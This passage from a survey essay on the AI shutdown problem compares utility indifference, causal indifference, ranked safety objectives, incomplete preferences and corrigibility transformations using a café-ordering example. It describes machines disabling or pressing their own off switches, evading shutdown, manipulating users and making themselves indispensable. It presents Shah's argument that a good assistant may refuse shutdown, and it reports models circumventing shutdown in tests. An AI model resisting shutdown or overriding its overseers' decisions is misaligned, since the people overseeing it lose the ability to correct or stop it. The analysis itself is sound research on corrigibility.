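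That last property causes problems. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the machine could build a small arm that presses its own button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The machine also won't make any extra effort to keep its successors under control. If it writes software for construction machinery, it will leave out a stop command if including one takes any extra work.

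Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later version, causal indifference, that repairs the second fault. The machine plans for two imagined cases, one with a shutdown order and one without, and ignores its own influence on which occurs. Since it always plans for a shutdown order, it has a reason to build successors that obey one.

The two versions treat ordering fish differently. As before, fish is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. In the causal version, k is the penalty for continuing after a shutdown command. The table gives the value of deferring minus the value of ordering fish immediately.

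| The customer | Ordinary machine | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and informed | 3.2 | 7.2 | k |
| Allows the order half the time, whatever she likes | −1.4 | 0 | k |
| Has mixed up the two buttons | −6 | −10.8 | k |

In the second column, the machine compares the order's expected value given her permission with its average value. The difference is Cov(π, U)/Pr(allow), so compensation removes the loss from needless stops, but her permission must still raise the order's expected value for the machine to defer. If she may be perverse, the machine defers when it is more than 50% sure that she is rational, instead of 65%. When the reward is unidentified and her answer is uninformative, the machine is exactly indifferent. If waiting then lowers the value of lunch by 0.1, it orders without asking, but if disabling the switch lowers the value by 0.1 more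 than waiting does, it leaves the switch alone. Carey found that a cruder version was similarly fragile.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that the compensation doesn't cancel incentives to press or disable the button that come from the normal reward itself. It suggests building the button so that doing either would use up substantial resources.

A machine with causal indifference defers in all three rows if k exceeds the loss from waiting. The unidentified reward then no longer affects whether the machine obeys, though it still affects what the machine proposes and whether the customer's veto benefits her.

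Carey and Everitt prove that people do at least as well as their neutral level, on average, if three conditions hold. The machine must shut down properly whenever people ask it to. People must ask whenever, given what they know, they expect continuing to be worse than stopping. And shutdown itself must not leave people below the neutral level, because otherwise a machine could make itself indispensable.

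The last two conditions refer to the human's true utility, so they are hard to check when behaviour doesn't identify the reward. The customer's choices between fish and curry, for example, don't show how bad it would be to have no lunch, so a machine couldn't use them to check that shutdown is harmless. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any task reward subject to the three conditions, but they acknowledge the difficulty that a designer with access to the true utility could simply maximise it.

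### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach leaves the machine with an incentive to finish its task but gives obedience more weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five objectives, listed here from highest to lowest weight: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

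For tasks worth between −10 and +10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are enough if any side effect incurs the full penalty. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting at once scores −1, a difference of 86 after weighting. If the customer allows fish at random half the time, waiting still loses 1.4 on the task, far less than the 86 it gains on the first objective. By Nayebi's first theorem, the best policy always waits, however often the human errs and whatever each side can see. The file assistant that ran legacy code without asking would therefore ask every time.

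The theorem doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about the reward. The machine waits whether its task reward is right, an average over θ₁ and θ₂, or reversed. It also waits when waiting is pointless, as when fish is worth either +10 or +4. In the model, somebody always answers. If a customer's phone were off, the machine would keep waiting and the customer would get no lunch.

Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that a machine can meet the corrigibility conditions and still do harm on average. Like Carey and Everitt, Nayebi derives a benefit only by assuming that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. If the customer likes curry and answers at random about fish, her expected reward is still −4.

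Nayebi bounds the chance that errors in learning or planning lead to a violation over many rounds. The corresponding guarantee of benefit is very weak, because it requires the expected task reward in every safe round to equal the maximum possible, and the formula then allows no error. Errors are also hard to bound when the reward is unidentified, since a machine that values fish at +10 when the true value is −8 is off by 18.

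Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large bonus for obeying may not be large enough. Suppose complying with a shutdown instruction earns 20, and the machine could gain 18 from each task it finishes. It complies if one task is left, but evades shutdown if two are left, because finishing both would gain it 36. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no limit. An infinite bonus fails too, because every option that includes compliance would be worth infinity and the machine couldn't choose among them, for example between fish and curry.

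Their solution is to give obeying the shutdown instruction strict priority. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of lunches can outweigh one act of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this ordering meets their conditions for shutdown while leaving the machine able to rank its tasks. They would build the ordering in by hand, because the machine could easily learn the wrong thing from preference data. For example, if the data didn't record whether the human wanted a shutdown at the time, the machine would learn whichever answer was more common.

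The machine still learns the task utility, and the earlier results still apply to it. If the customer has given no shutdown instruction and her answer about fish would be uninformative, the machine orders fish without asking. Strict priority makes the machine obey an order to stop but gives it no reason to seek one. Nayebi's machine does seek one, because waiting is its highest objective.

Benavoli and colleagues also assume that people make mistakes about tasks but never about shutdown. The machine then doesn't have to work out what a press of the shutdown button means, but it obeys every mistaken press. The car taking a toddler to preschool would now stop if the toddler pressed the button. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surroundings should make stopping safe, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off. That is reasonable for aircraft, but much harder for a machine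 whose work nobody else can take over.

Their model takes the shutdown instruction as given. If the model included time, a machine could comply perfectly with the instruction and still prefer never to receive it, because it could do more tasks without being shut down. They acknowledge that the machine might accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the button later, and they leave time and implementation to future work. *Absolutist AI* (2023) addresses this case by adding a second absolute duty not to interfere with the button. The paper expects the machine to look for loopholes, so designers would have to specify both duties precisely and train the machine adequately to follow them.

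### Removing the preference for staying on

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as an engineering problem that decision theorists should take up. He proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what happens when the shutdown button is unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. He proposes giving the machine no preference either way. This builds into the machine the kind of incomparability that Benavoli and colleagues used to describe people's tastes.

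The machine has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. It prefers a good lunch today to a bad lunch today, but has no preference between running for one day and running for two. This differs from valuing them equally, because then a slightly better lunch on the second day would make it prefer running for two days. With incomplete preferences, it still has no preference after that improvement. *The Veto Variable* argues that agents treat human oversight as a disadvantage, but it assumes complete preferences and acknowledges that its argument does not cover such machines.

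Under this proposal, a machine doesn't need to be uncertain about the reward to leave its off switch alone. But its inability to identify the reward still matters when it compares courses of action of equal length. If fish and curry take equally long to serve, the machine orders whichever has the higher average value, and a customer who can't tell it what she likes may get the dish she likes less.

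In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and still fall short of corrigibility, because the machine treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Hudson's alternative starts from almost any goal and changes how the machine scores its actions. First, the machine gets a way to refuse corrections that uses no resources, so it has no reason to use resources to block them. Then, as soon as it chooses an action, it receives the value that action would have had if it had refused all corrections. It also receives a small bonus for accepting corrections.

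Consider the customer who stops fish orders half the time, regardless of what she likes. Suppose the machine could disable her switch for a penalty of 0.5, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Order fish, refuse correction | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Order fish, accept correction | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Disable the switch, order fish, refuse correction | 2.3 | 2.3 |
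| Disable the switch, order fish, accept correction | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The machine now orders fish and lets her stop it. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests a correction. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself, and disabling the switch must leave the machine at least slightly worse off. An extension covers successors, provided the designer can list the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

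The method works on nearly any goal, so it works equally well on an average over θ₁ and θ₂ or on a reward that is wrong. The machine pursues whichever goal it has until a correction arrives, and has no particular reason to ask for one. It also scores each plan as if nobody will interrupt it, so it won't take precautions in case it is stopped halfway. Hudson warns that a machine can do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop.

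### Whether a good assistant should sometimes refuse

Shah questions whether refusing shutdown is a fault. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, parents who care about the toddler won't grant the wish. Similarly, a well-specified assistant, with the right candidate rewards and the right model of human behaviour, refuses to switch off only when refusing is better for the person it serves. Shah also doesn't object to an assistant that ends up maximising a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to write them down wrongly, but this assistant would take great care to learn the right one. With billions of years ahead of it, it could spend a thousand of them learning a single bit about the reward, if that bit had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result.

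On this view, assistance games define the problem without solving it. Shah calls them "math poetry about what we want" and says they don't tell anyone how to build such a machine. He also concedes that a slightly wrong model of human behaviour might produce a slightly wrong reward and then a catastrophe. But he doubts that a machine would easily learn a reward that tolerates murder, because people give so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered.

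That is a fair point about large and obvious harms, at least if the machine interprets the evidence roughly as people do. It helps less when the reward is unidentified, because no amount of observation can supply the missing information.

The café machine whose prior left it almost certain that the customer likes fish assigns a probability of 1.3% to her liking curry. If she errs 2% of the time, it orders fish without waiting for her. This is right by the machine's own estimate, and Shah's defence applies in full. But if the prior is wrong and she likes curry, she gets −8.

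Suppose the designer makes the machine wait anyway. If she likes fish, her mistakes lower the average from 10 to 9.8. If she likes curry, she stops all but 2% of the orders, and the average rises from −8 to −0.16. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that she likes curry is above about 2.5%. The machine assigns this a probability of 1.3%, but a designer who distrusts the machine's prior could easily put it higher. The designer can't leave this calculation to the machine, because it would use the same prior.

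Carey and Everitt identify another problem with relying on an assistant's judgement. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out whether she really values the conversation, and then does the opposite of what she orders. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if she came to want the chatbot simply to obey her, this policy would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for a chatbot that shut down. Such an assistant may serve the preferences it inferred very well and still leave her unable to change her mind.

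### The assumptions behind the worry

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown depends on assumptions that its defenders haven't supported. A machine may have many goals, including respect for people, and a catastrophe would hinder most goals. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that the machine would resist shutdown overall.

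Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out how a shutdown request can change the machine's preferences. His example is his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request can change a machine's preferences in two ways. It can be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, as in assistance games. A machine that cares about respecting people can also prefer not to ignore the request, even without such evidence.

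An unidentified reward weakens only the first of these. If the customer would make the same request under every remaining reward function, the request isn't evidence about which one is hers, though it may still give the machine information about the world. The second doesn't depend on evidence, but it is an extra preference, much like those that Nayebi and Benavoli and colleagues install deliberately. Thorstad replies that defenders of the worry must show why capable machines would lack this preference.

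A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar is closer to the problem of unidentified rewards. They assume that a machine is equally likely to learn each reward function that fits its training. For each function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the machine can keep revisiting. The resulting function fits the training equally well and favours staying on if the machine gives enough weight to future rewards. If there are many such states, the machine is therefore unlikely to shut down.

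Thorstad objects to the assumption that all candidates are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in training. The objection is a good one, because training may favour some candidates heavily, but it replaces one unproved prior with another. How a model generalises about snakes is also only indirect evidence of how it will respond to its own shutdown.

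Thorstad's other objection is that training a machine towards Thornley's preferences can reduce its performance. In one small grid, a machine can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps. An ordinary machine presses the button and collects both coins. The trained machine has no preference between the shorter and longer games and chooses between them at random, however many coins the longer one offers. Designers who overestimate the danger may accept such losses unnecessarily.

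The loss is real if the coins measure what people want. When the reward is unidentified, a longer run gives the machine more time to pursue its average reward, which may or may not help anyone. The example therefore shows that the method can lose a lot of value when the machine has the right reward, but it doesn't show that the loss is too great to accept when the reward may be wrong.

### Optimal players and trained models

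Every theorem about the off-switch game describes a player that holds explicit probabilities over reward functions and picks the action with the best expected value. Developers create a language model differently, by adjusting a network's parameters until its outputs score well on the training examples. Shah describes this as a search over programs, in which the intelligent behaviour comes from the learned program and developers constrain only what it does on the training inputs. Some programs that score well would keep track of what people might want and narrow down the possibilities, but others would produce the same outputs without representing that uncertainty.

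For example, suppose two machines both learn to ask before ordering an unfamiliar dish. One computes Δ and asks when it is positive. The other has learned that asking about new dishes scores well. If the customer becomes unreliable, the first may stop asking while the second keeps asking. If a new request doesn't look like a dish, the second may fail to ask when the first would. The developers can't tell from behaviour in training which machine they have. They face the identification problem again, this time in inferring the machine's reasoning.

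A trained model may not behave as an optimal player would. A negative Δ proves that an optimal player would bypass the human, but a trained model might still defer out of habit. Training a model in an assistance game also doesn't guarantee that it will defer for the reason the theorem gives, or that it will keep deferring in situations unlike its training.

Nayebi says in a 2025 preprint that the remaining challenge is the ordinary one of data coverage and generalisation, and in the published version that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models. That challenge is large because the error bound must hold for every possible history, including emergencies that no training set contains. Hudson argues that rewarding a model for accepting corrections should encourage it to accept them even if it isn't really optimising a goal, but makes no firm claim about what the network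 learns internally.

Carey and Everitt define control by what the machine does, which avoids part of the problem because testers don't need to know how it reasons. But their definition requires obedience and vigilance with probability one, which no finite set of tests can establish. Thorstad reports that some current models have circumvented shutdown to finish a task, and that clearer instructions removed this behaviour in some tests.
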